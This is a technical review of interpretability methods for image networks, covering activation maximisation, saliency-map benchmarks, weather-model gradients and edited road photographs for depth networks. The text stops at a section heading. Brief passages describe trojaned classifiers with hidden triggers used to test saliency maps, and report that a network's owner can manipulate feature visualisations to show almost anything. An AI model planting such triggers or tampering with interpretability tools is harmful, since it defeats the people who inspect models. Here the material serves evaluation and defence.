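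Jitter, which shifts the image slightly at random before each step, can reverse the result. If the image moves by −1, 0 or +1 pixels with equal probability, then over many steps the search maximises the average of the filter (−1, 2, −1) over three positions, which has the weights (−1, 1, 0, 1, −1)/3. A single bright pixel in the middle, which the filter responds to most, scores zero on average, so the search brightens the pixels on either side instead.

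### Why researchers use constraints anyway

Without constraints, activation maximisation usually produces noise. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the gradient, which often has large components in fine, rapidly varying patterns. Networks respond strongly to these patterns even though they make up relatively little of natural images. The same sensitivity allows adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a network to make a mistake.

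Besides smoothness penalties and jitter, researchers commonly use:

- a norm penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values and so discourages extreme values;
- a search over frequencies, which builds the image from waves instead of separate pixels. One version, MaCo, fixes the strength of each frequency at the average for a dataset and adjusts only the phases, meaning the positions of the waves, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) explains;
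- a generator prior, which uses a model that generates images to keep the search close to realistic ones.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why none of these is a neutral clean-up. If R(x) is the penalty, maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to

exp(f(x) − λR(x))

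The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about which images are likely, and the result mixes that assumption with the unit's own preference.

Assuming that fine detail is an artefact is also riskier with image-to-image networks. A classifier can often ignore single pixels, but a denoiser or super-resolution network has to deal with them. If a unit in such a network responds to fine speckle, a smoothness penalty will hide that response.

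### Choosing a target in an image-to-image network

The user can maximise a hidden channel, one output pixel or an output region. Maximising a hidden channel works much as it does in a classifier. The channel's feature map has a value at every position, so the user maximises either the value at one position or the average over all positions.

Maximising a channel's average activation over all positions tends to produce repeated patterns. If a channel applies the filter (−1, 2, −1) at every position, followed by a ReLU, the best input with pixels between 0 and 1 is a row of alternating dark and bright pixels. Each bright pixel contributes 2, and the ReLU sets the negative results at the dark pixels to zero. The resulting picture shows stripes, although a single bright pixel on a dark background is enough to activate the filter fully. Zhu and Cangelosi interpret repeated ladybirds and butterflies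 in the pictures from one classifier as a sign that it relies on local features. That may be right, but a target that averages over positions could also produce the repetition.

If the target is a single output pixel, the search can only shape the part of the image inside that pixel's receptive field. The rest stays as noise, or fades if there is a norm penalty. If the target is an output region, its pixel values must be reduced to one number, and average brightness is as poor a choice here as it is for saliency maps. For a denoiser that computes a weighted average of nearby pixels with positive weights, the input that maximises average brightness is a white patch.

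In a segmentation network, the natural target is a class score at one pixel or over a region. Zhu and Cangelosi advise maximising the score rather than the probability the network calculates from it, because the probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. If a pixel has scores of 0 for "tumour" and −5 for "healthy", the probability of tumour is 99.3%, the same as for scores of 5 and 0. Maximising the probability could therefore produce an image that is very unlike healthy tissue but contains little that resembles a tumour.

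Regression outputs, such as rainfall or distance, are harder still. A classifier is trained to give high "bee" scores to pictures of bees and low scores to everything else, so raising the score has a reasonable chance of producing something bee-like. A rainfall network is trained to predict the correct amount of rain, but many different cloud patterns can go with heavy rain, and the search may have no characteristic pattern to converge on.

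The search also continues past the heaviest rain in the training data, towards values that no radar has ever measured. Training never corrected the network there, so noise may raise the output as effectively as any cloud. Classifiers have this problem too, but their classes at least give the search a recognisable pattern to find. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn tried the method on GREMLIN, but it failed. Designed inputs avoid the problem because the user draws the pattern instead of searching for it.

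### Hidden channels in brain-tumour networks

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019) made one of the few attempts at activation maximisation on image-to-image networks, in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*. They trained three networks to outline tumours in brain scans: two U-Nets with different encoders, and a simpler encoder-decoder without skip connections. They then searched for four-channel images that maximised the activation of individual hidden filters.

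Without constraints, the images were noisy, repeating patterns. Natekar and colleagues added norm and total variation penalties. During the search, they also shifted the image by about 8 pixels and rotated it by about 10 degrees. They added a style term to pull the image towards the average scan in the dataset, but their printed formula gives this term the wrong sign, which would push the image away from the average. The constrained images had smoother textures and distinct shapes.

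The style term can make such a picture misleading. As Natekar and colleagues strengthened it, the image looked more like a brain-shaped ellipse. Someone who saw only the final picture might conclude that the filter had learned the brain's outline, but the outline came at least partly from the template.

Natekar and colleagues checked the constrained pictures only by comparing them by eye with the unconstrained ones. The comparison shows that the constraints reduce noise, as intended, but not that the filters respond to the shapes in the pictures. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the pictures faithfully reflect what the filters detect. They also found them harder to interpret than pictures from networks that process ordinary photographs.

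Natekar and colleagues had better evidence about some of the filters from another method, network dissection. It marks the places in real scans where a filter's activation is in its top 1% and compares them with the labelled tumour. Some filters matched the whole tumour quite well. Natekar and colleagues suggest relating these results to the synthetic pictures, but did not do this. Without that step, the pictures are at most a source of ideas about the filters.

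### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

A useful picture of what a unit responds to should help people predict its response to new images. Three experiments on classifiers tested whether synthetic pictures do this, using a popular method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. Each compared the synthetic pictures with natural examples, the real images in a dataset that activate the unit most.

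In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel of the Inception V1 classifier strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. For reference, they had nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either all synthetic or all natural. The channels came from many layers of the network.

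The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with natural ones, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural pictures. With no reference pictures, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with natural ones. With only one strongly activating picture, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic and 73% for natural.

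Experts did no better than lay people, and channels selected for their clear pictures gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones. The synthetic pictures are therefore informative, but less so than a simple search through the dataset.

One objection is that natural examples have an unfair advantage because the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to know how networks behave on natural images. This is a fair answer for most purposes, but people can still succeed at the task by matching whole scenes, without knowing which part the channel responds to. Supporters of synthetic pictures claim that these pictures are better at isolating that part. Zhu and Cangelosi, for instance, repeat the claim that optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that merely occur alongside them.

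Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim by asking people to predict the result of a box test. They took a photograph that activated a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square hidden. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. The experiment had 50 crowd workers for each kind of reference picture, and two of the researchers also took the test:

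| Reference pictures | Crowd workers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic pictures were no better than the alternatives at showing which part of an image mattered, and none of the pictures helped much. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose hidden area had less contrast. Natural examples had done better than synthetic pictures in the earlier experiment but did not here, perhaps because matching whole scenes doesn't help when both copies show the same scene.

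*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks. It collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. Participants answered about 80% correctly with natural examples, and did better with them than with synthetic pictures in every network where the paper compared the two. Synthetic pictures from a network trained to resist adversarial changes were more helpful than those from its ordinary counterpart, but still far less helpful than natural examples.

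In a slightly harder version of the task, run on two of the networks, participants judged photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones in the dataset. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures and also fell sharply with natural examples, so people can learn little from either kind of picture about how a unit behaves away from its extremes. This is a serious limitation for image-to-image networks, whose users mostly care about ordinary outputs.

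Natural examples are still the obvious first step, because finding them requires only running the network on the dataset and sorting the results. However, things that usually appear together in photographs, such as a dog's eyes and its face, are hard to separate, and the dataset may not contain the pattern that a unit responds to most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in early layers often respond to only a few patches, sometimes just one. Because the whole image then reveals little, the paper shows those patches instead. In an image-to-image network, the user can similarly crop each example to the receptive field of the unit or output pixel.

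### Do synthetic and natural images take the same route?

A synthetic picture might activate a unit for different reasons than a real image does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception V1. They chose units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. For each class, they used rank correlation to compare the activations that a synthetic picture and real photographs produced in every earlier layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

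Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat resembled real cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza does. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some agreement near the end is unavoidable, because the search maximises a unit in the last layer.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that activation maximisation pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. The evidence supports this for class scores in one classifier. In the early layers, a different texture or background could explain why the network's responses to the pictures and to natural images have little in common, without making the pictures wrong, as they partly concede. But the mismatch extends to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce responses somewhat like those to a photo of a cat.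 They also showed that someone who can modify a network can make these pictures show almost anything while barely changing how the network treats real images.

The test could be adapted to an output pixel of an image-to-image network. The user could measure how similar the synthetic input is to real inputs that give a high value at that pixel. The similarity among those real inputs would be the upper reference, and their similarity to randomly chosen inputs would be the lower one. In a U-Net, this comparison would be particularly interesting at the bottleneck, because activation maximisation may be able to raise the output mainly through the uppermost skip connection, while real images also affect it through the bottleneck.

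### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a perfect search could establish. Suppose a user knows which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values, knows both values, and must predict the function's value for some other input. A guess halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the known inputs guarantees a better result. The user can't even be sure whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

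Two networks can produce the same activation maximisation pictures but respond differently to other inputs. For example, for a single pixel x between 0 and 1, the functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so they produce the same pictures. At x = 0.5, however, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999.

The result holds even if the user knows that the function always rises with each pixel, or that it is convex. It also holds for a weighted sum of two or more pixels. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first equals 0.9 and the second equals 0.1.

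The result for weighted sums depends on Geirhos and colleagues' assumption that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Under a unit-norm limit, the best input is proportional to the weights, as in the filter example, and the maximum and minimum values give the weights' scale and any constant term. Together, the pictures and these values determine the whole function. This works only for linear functions, whose weights the user could read directly or get by computing one gradient.

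Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about saliency scores, this theorem concerns the worst case. Trained networks may behave more regularly, and in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people using the pictures predicted correctly 82% of the time, which is better than guessing. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method with examples from the dataset to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

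### More natural pictures of newer targets

Recent studies often maximise targets other than single channels, partly because one channel can respond to several unrelated things. *SALVE* (2025) maximises features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It uses the usual norm penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the similarity between a layer's activations and a direction representing a concept such as "boat". The resulting pictures are consistent with natural examples of the same concepts, which is reassuring, but both come from the same direction in the same layer, and neither shows that the direction represents the concept correctly.

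Zhou and colleagues try to make the pictures more natural by using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They don't look for a single maximum. If p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model, they draw images with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(β f(x))

At β = 0, these are ordinary generated images, and a larger β favours images that activate the feature more. Suppose f is 5 for one image in a hundred and 1 for the rest. Setting β to 1 then raises the share of strongly activating images from 1% to about 36%.

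They compared this method with MaCo and with a method that searches over text prompts, using 100 random features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four pictures for clarity, without knowing which method had made them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people's average ratings were 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MaCo and 1.95 for the text-prompt method. Pictures from all three methods activated the features about equally strongly.

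The new pictures are clearly easier to interpret, but the raters did not have to predict how a feature would respond to an image, so the study doesn't show that their interpretations were right. The raters also did not rate natural examples, which had worked better than synthetic pictures in two of the three earlier experiments and equally well in the other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model may be biased towards natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

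This kind of prior could help with output pixels by keeping the search away from noise. But it requires a generative model of the right kind of data, such as satellite images or brain scans. A good generator of brain scans would also tend to produce a convincing brain whatever the filter responded to, much as the style term did in Natekar and colleagues' pictures.

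## How well do the maps do where the right answer is known?

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network uses, so there is usually nothing to check a saliency map against. To get around this, researchers have deleted the marked pixels to see how the output changes, trained networks on data made so that the relevant pixels are known, and compared saliency maps for weather models with calculations from physics. Many compare the map with the outline of the object in the picture, which is the least suitable reference, though the easiest to get.

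### Deletion and insertion scores

In a deletion test, the tester removes pixels from the picture in order of their score in the map, highest first, and runs the network after each step. If the map puts the important pixels first, the target's value should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the tester starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so the value should rise quickly. The usual measure is the target's average value over all the steps, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

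The two scores can disagree about the same map. Take the earlier function min(1, x₁ + x₂), add a third pixel x₃ that has no effect, and let all three pixels equal 1. Two maps both rank x₁ first but disagree about which pixel comes second:

| Ranking in the map | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

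The deletion score is better for the first map, which marks both redundant pixels. The insertion score is the same for both maps, because one pixel is enough to restore the output.

Both tests suit class probabilities, which should fall when evidence for the class is removed. Deleting a cloud from GREMLIN's input could raise or lower its radar estimate, so for a regression output the tester has to record the size of the change rather than look for a fall.

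Each step of a deletion test is a box test with an irregular box, so the result depends on the fill value. Once half the pixels are grey, the picture is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on, and the output may collapse for that reason alone. The map's texture also matters. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels of a speckled map covers the picture with dots, which would probably disturb a denoiser more than one grey patch of the same total area, even if the speckle were random.

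*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that search for the best regions to mask lead on these two scores. This is expected, because these methods look for the regions whose masking changes the output most, and the tests measure almost the same thing. A high score shows that the search worked, but not that the network's response to masked pictures explains its response to whole ones.

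*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) tries to remove the off-distribution problem for classifiers by training the network on pictures with the same kind of deletion used in the test. The tester deletes one patch at a time, records how far the class score falls, and computes the rank correlation between these falls and the map's total score for each patch. However, the map then explains the network trained with deletions, which may use different evidence from the original network. Like any box test, deleting single patches also misses redundant evidence.

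### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took the idea of retraining further. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the average colour, starting with those that score highest in its map.
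3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The further the accuracy falls, the better the map.

The new classifier was trained only on altered pictures, so a fall in accuracy must come from lost information. Hooker and colleagues found that a retrained classifier still identified more than 60% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, after 90% of the pixels had been replaced at random. A network that had not been retrained would have failed almost completely on such pictures, and a deletion test would have made the missing pixels look important.

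Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients or ordinary SmoothGrad lowered accuracy no more than deleting random pixels. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat random deletion. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other uses their variance over the noisy copies of the image.

ROAR can still give a correct map a bad score. Suppose again that a network uses pixel x₁ and that x₃ always has the same value as x₁. A faithful map marks x₁. When x₁ is deleted and a new network is trained, that network learns to use x₃ instead, so accuracy stays the same and the map appears worthless. ROAR is therefore closer to a measure of what information the task requires than of what the first network used. Speckled maps are especially likely to score badly, because a new network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours.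 This may partly explain why the raw gradient methods did so badly.

The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a map marks the whole of a bird, deleting the marked area leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new classifier can learn to recognise birds by the hole. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* calls this information leakage and avoids it by choosing the patches without regard to the map or the label.

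ROAR has a further problem with image-to-image networks, because each output pixel has its own map. Deleting the top-ranked input pixels for one output also removes information that neighbouring outputs depend on. The tester would have to either retrain for a single output position or merge thousands of maps into one and lose the information about which inputs affected which output.

### A benchmark for segmentation networks

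Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, run deletion tests on segmentation networks without retraining them. They test three pretrained networks (DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP) on two sets of labelled photographs (Pascal VOC and SBD). The target region M is the area with the picture's most common object label, and the value to explain, s, is the average probability that the network gives that label within M.

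They compare four methods:

- Seg-Grad-CAM;
- Seg-XRes-CAM;
- a box test on a 14×14 grid, which records the fall in s;
- Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), their own method, which combines the previous two.

If G is a pixel's score from Seg-XRes-CAM and R its score from the box test, both between 0 and 1, DEA gives the pixel

0.65 × G × (1 + 0.35 × R) + 0.35 × R

A pixel gets 0.65 if only Seg-XRes-CAM marks it fully, 0.35 if only the box test does, and about 1.23 if both do.

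To test a map, Sakib and colleagues replace its top 20% of pixels within M with a mean value. If s falls to s′, the target deletion drop is

(s − s′) / s

Hiding the top 20% of the pixels outside M in the same way gives the off-target drop. Leakage is the size of the off-target drop divided by the size of the target drop. If hiding pixels inside M takes s from 0.8 to 0.4 and hiding pixels outside M takes it from 0.8 to 0.6, the drops are 0.5 and 0.25 as fractions of the original s, and the leakage is 0.5.

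The box test did best on target deletion and had the smallest off-target drop. On SBD, hiding the top pixels lowered s by about 22% with Seg-XRes-CAM and by at least 45% with the box test. On Pascal VOC, the drops were about 29% and at least 52%. DEA scored between these two methods and beat both gradient methods on target deletion in every run that compared them.

Target deletion favours the box test and DEA almost by construction, because it measures how far s falls when the highest-scoring pixels are hidden, and the box test scores each cell by how far s falls when that cell is hidden. DEA includes the box test's scores, so it shares this advantage. Sakib and colleagues designed both the benchmark and DEA, although they report that DEA does not win on every measure and that they ran no significance tests.

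The insertion scores come out quite differently. Here the tester starts from a blank picture and restores the top 20% of the pixels within M:

| Method | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| DEA | 0.114 | 0.074 |
| Box test | 0.097 | 0.031 |

The method that scores best on deletion scores worst on insertion in both collections. Sakib and colleagues say that insertion favours broad maps and advise against ranking methods by it alone. They may be right, but the same objection applies to deletion, which favours maps that are themselves made by deletion. Scores also vary widely between runs. On SBD, the standard deviation for Seg-Grad-CAM is 0.196, about two-thirds of its score.

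The leakage measure has a more basic fault. It penalises a map for picking out influential pixels outside the target, but a segmentation network may well use the road to recognise a car. If one pixel outside M strongly affects s, a map that correctly ranks it first among the outside pixels gets a large off-target drop and counts as leaky, while a map that wrongly ranks it last gets no drop and counts as clean. The test also always takes the top 20% of the outside pixels, even if the map scores them all close to zero, so it does not measure how much credit the map places outside the target.

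Another weakness is that dividing by s inflates the change when s is small. The average off-target drop for Seg-XRes-CAM on Pascal VOC was 0.982, but it was about 2.565 for DeepLabV3 and only 0.265 and 0.116 for the other two networks. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so a value of 2.565 must come from pictures in which s rose sharply when the surroundings were removed, which can happen only if s was small to begin with. Such pictures can easily get into the test because M comes from the human label, whether or not the network found the object.

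To test robustness, Sakib and colleagues slightly altered the picture with noise, blur, brightness, contrast or a mirror flip, then correlated the new map with the old one. Seg-XRes-CAM had the best score, 0.978 on both collections, and was also the fastest method. The box test was the least stable. But a method that doesn't use the network at all, such as an edge detector, would also do well on this measure. If a small change to the picture alters what the network does, a faithful map should change too.

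Coarse grids also limit box tests. Each cell in the 14×14 grid is 16 pixels wide, and Sakib and colleagues found that their maps missed thin structures. Such a grid would be nearly useless for a network that outlines blood vessels a few pixels across.

### Data with a planted answer

Deletion tests use the network's own behaviour as the reference. Another approach is to construct the data so that the correct contributions are known from the start. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) did this for climate science in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with realistic spatial correlations, and calculated one output for each map by adding up a separate function of each grid cell:

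T = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃) + …

The true contribution of cell j is gⱼ(xⱼ). They then trained a fully connected network, which predicted T almost perfectly, and compared its saliency maps with the true contributions. The network had a single numerical output, so explaining it is closer to explaining one output pixel of a rainfall network than to explaining a classifier.

Integrated gradients, gradient times input and the basic form of LRP matched the true contributions well, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad matched them poorly. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the rule used for GREMLIN's LRP maps, could not distinguish cells that raised the output from cells that lowered it.

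The plain gradient does poorly because it measures sensitivity, while the benchmark tests for contributions. If every function gⱼ is 0 at the baseline, integrated gradients gives exactly gⱼ(xⱼ) for any network that has learned the sum. Its good result is then less impressive, because the method and the benchmark define the right answer in the same way. A sum of separate functions also leaves out the hard cases, such as min(x₁, x₂), where pixels act together and methods divide the credit differently. The good result for integrated gradients here is therefore compatible with its doing no better than chance in ROAR.

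*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) uses classifiers with trojans, which are hidden responses deliberately trained into a network. When a certain trigger appears in a picture, the classifier gives a class chosen in advance. The saliency map for that class should mark the trigger, and the tester can check this because they know where the trigger is.

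They scored 16 methods from a standard software library by adding up the pixel-by-pixel differences between each map and a mask with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector and a blank map. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except one lost to the blank map in nearly every case. The exception was Zeiler and Fergus's box test from 2013.

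The way error is measured explains much of why a method can lose to a blank map. Suppose a picture has 100 pixels and the trigger covers 4. The blank map is wrong by 1 at each of the 4, for a total error of 4. A map that gives the trigger a perfect 1 and every other pixel 0.05 has an error of 96 × 0.05 = 4.8, so it loses, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. Gradient methods tend to leave faint scores like these all over the picture, while box tests give pixels far from the trigger scores near zero, because covering them hardly changes the output. Still, the blank map is easy to beat, since marking one trigger pixel correctly and leaving the rest blank is enough. The comparison with the edge detector is probably more informative, and it showed that most methods did at least reflect something about the network.

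Triggers also suit box tests unusually well because they are compact, cause a strong response in the network, and have no redundant copy elsewhere in the picture. Evidence in a satellite image or a brain scan is rarely so concentrated.

### Weather models with a physical reference

Weather forecasting offers a reference that doesn't depend on deletion or artificial data. A forecast model takes fields such as wind, temperature and humidity and returns the same fields at a later time, so an AI weather model is an image-to-image network in the sense used here. Forecasters have long wanted to know where a small change in today's weather would most affect a storm tomorrow. For conventional models, which solve physical equations, they calculate this with an adjoint, a companion program that passes derivatives backwards through the forecast. Higgs (2026) notes that the adjoint is closely related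 to the plain gradient map of a neural network.

The mathematics is the same. Many AI weather models predict 6 hours ahead, and their users feed each forecast back in to go further. A 36-hour forecast then takes six steps, from the initial state s₀ to s₆. If Jₖ is the Jacobian of step k and T is the quantity of interest, the gradient with respect to the initial state is

∂T/∂s₀ = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ J₃ᵀ J₄ᵀ J₅ᵀ J₆ᵀ ∂T/∂s₆

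where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Backpropagation computes this product for a neural network, and an adjoint computes the corresponding one for a physical model.

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared sensitivity maps from the AI model FourCastNetv2 and a physical model for Xynthia, a cyclone that hit western Europe in February 2010. The target was the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay after 36 hours. The two models' maps had very similar structures.

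Baño-Medina and colleagues also changed the initial weather in the direction the gradients indicated. They scaled the changes to the uncertainty in the starting conditions and tracked how they grew. According to their institute, CW3E (2025), the AI model's response closely resembled the physical model's. This test matters because the changes were large enough for forecasters to care about.

The agreement is hard to explain as an artefact of the saliency method, because the physical model contains no ReLUs, skip connections or trained weights, and a map that merely traced the clouds in the input would be unlikely to match it. But the comparison mainly tests the network, not the faithfulness of the gradient map. The plain gradient is the network's derivative by definition, so the map is accurate as long as the calculation is correct. If the maps had differed, the natural conclusion would have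 been that the network had learned different physics or that the physical model was wrong.

The evidence comes from one storm and mostly from comparing patterns by eye. CW3E's maps use different colour scales, so they show where the sensitivities lie but not whether they are equally strong. Some of the paired variables also differ, such as potential temperature in the physical model and air temperature in the AI model. Still, few image-to-image networks have an outside reference this good, and super-resolution and medical segmentation have nothing comparable.

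### Larger models and object outlines

In these other fields, researchers often fall back on object outlines. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, asked whether maps from larger classifiers fit the outlines better. They tested eleven models, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million, on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. They made the maps with five methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

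One of the two scores, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the labelled area, where K is the number of pixels in that area. Across both scores, 42 of 90 statistical comparisons between models of different sizes showed a significant difference. The largest model came first in only 11 of these 42, and most of the differences were small.

The maps of all the models were poor, which limits what the comparison can reveal. A map of random numbers would on average get a rank accuracy equal to the share of the picture that the labelled area covers. Set beside that figure, the results for the smallest and largest ResNet are:

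| Pictures | Random map | Plain gradient, ResNet-18 | Plain gradient, ResNet-101 | Grad-CAM, ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.337 | 0.345 | 0.368 | 0.411 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.258 | 0.253 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

The plain gradient did worse relative to chance on the pet pictures than on either set of X-rays, although Cedro and Chlebus describe the pet pictures as the most favourable case and the collapsed-lung scores as near zero.

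Their second score, which averages the share of positive scores inside the outline and the share of negative scores outside it, has a similar problem. For methods without negative scores, such as Grad-CAM, Cedro and Chlebus give the chance level as 0, but an evenly grey map would score half the labelled share, or about 0.149 for the pets. ResNet-18's 0.181 is therefore only slightly better than chance.

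Even a perfect fit to the outline would not show that a map is faithful, because a faithful map shows what the network used and the outline shows only where the object is. A faithful map would match the outline only if the network used the whole object and nothing else. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung from something elsewhere on the X-ray, a faithful map should miss the labelled area. Most of the models distinguished healthy from collapsed lungs fairly well, and Cedro and Chlebus suggest that they may have relied on such cues. But the models may equally have used the right area without the maps showing it, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

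The same objection applies to *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025), which finds that several kinds of map are inconsistent and often incomplete when judged against object masks. A network may need only a dog's face to recognise the dog, in which case a map that covers only the face is correct. The paper also uses a separate segmentation model to turn combined maps into full object masks. These may be useful as masks, but their outlines come partly from a model that had no part in the network's decision.

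Outlines are an even worse reference for a segmentation network, because its output is itself an outline. The circular Seg-Grad-CAM map described earlier, made at the last layer, would score very well whenever the segmentation was good.

A labelled area is a better reference if someone first checks that it affects the output. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* does this for models that answer questions about X-rays in words. It edits the labelled region and keeps the cases in which the edit shows that the region caused the answer. Across six models, the eleven existing methods it tested often failed to find the evidence. The check doesn't rule out that other regions mattered too, and the paper proposes a competing method that measures effects through similar interventions. But a map that misses a region that passed this check has left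 out something the model used, whereas a poor fit to an unchecked outline doesn't show that.

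## What other tests can be run on the same network?

A heatmap shows where in the input the evidence lies, but not which property of the picture matters there or how the information reaches the output. A user can investigate the property by editing it in the picture, and the route to the output by changing the network's internal activations during a run. Training a new network with less information instead tests what the task requires.

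### Moving and resizing cars

A designed input is an artificial or edited image made to vary one property, like the artificial clouds that Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn gave to GREMLIN. They treat building such inputs as the last and most laborious step, and advise starting with the network's biggest successes and failures because extreme behaviour gives the clearest clues.

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, used edited photographs to find out how four depth networks (MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner) judge distance in road scenes. Geometry offers them two main cues for the distance Z of a car. One is its apparent size:

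Z = f × H / h

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height and h is its height in the picture. The other cue is position, because on a flat road nearer cars touch the ground lower in the picture:

Z = f × Y / d

Y is the height of the camera above the road, and d is the number of pixels between the horizon and the point where the car touches the ground.

Suppose that f is 700 pixels, the camera is 1.6 metres above the road and the car is 1.4 metres tall. At 10 metres, the car is 98 pixels tall and touches the ground 112 pixels below the horizon. At 20 metres, both numbers halve, to 49 and 56. In ordinary photographs, size and position imply the same distance, so we can't tell which cue a network uses by measuring its accuracy on them. But if someone pastes in a car that is 98 pixels tall and touches the ground 56 pixels below the horizon, its size implies 10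 metres and its position implies 20.

Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of the KITTI collection of road scenes and pasted them into places where a car could plausibly be. They made 1,862 combinations of object and scene, and increased each object's distance from 1 to 3 times its original value in steps of 0.1. They read the estimated depth from a flat part of the car's front or rear, so that the car's apparent length would not affect the measurement.

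| What changes with distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Position and size | Close to correct in three networks, too far in LKVOLearner |
| Position only | Roughly follows the position, but too short in Semodepth and too far in the others |
| Size only | No change in any network |

The last row is striking because a car that shrinks to a third of its size while its wheels stay in place ought to look three times as far away. Van Dijk and de Croon's conclusion that the networks ignore apparent size is slightly too strong. The test shows that the networks use position when the two cues conflict, but a network might still use size if something hid the bottom of the car. Size also has some effect in the second row, where MonoDepth's estimates varied more than when both cues changed.

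A heatmap could hardly have given this result. Measuring a car's height and measuring its position both require its bottom edge, so a map that marks that edge is compatible with either cue.

### Camera angle and shadows

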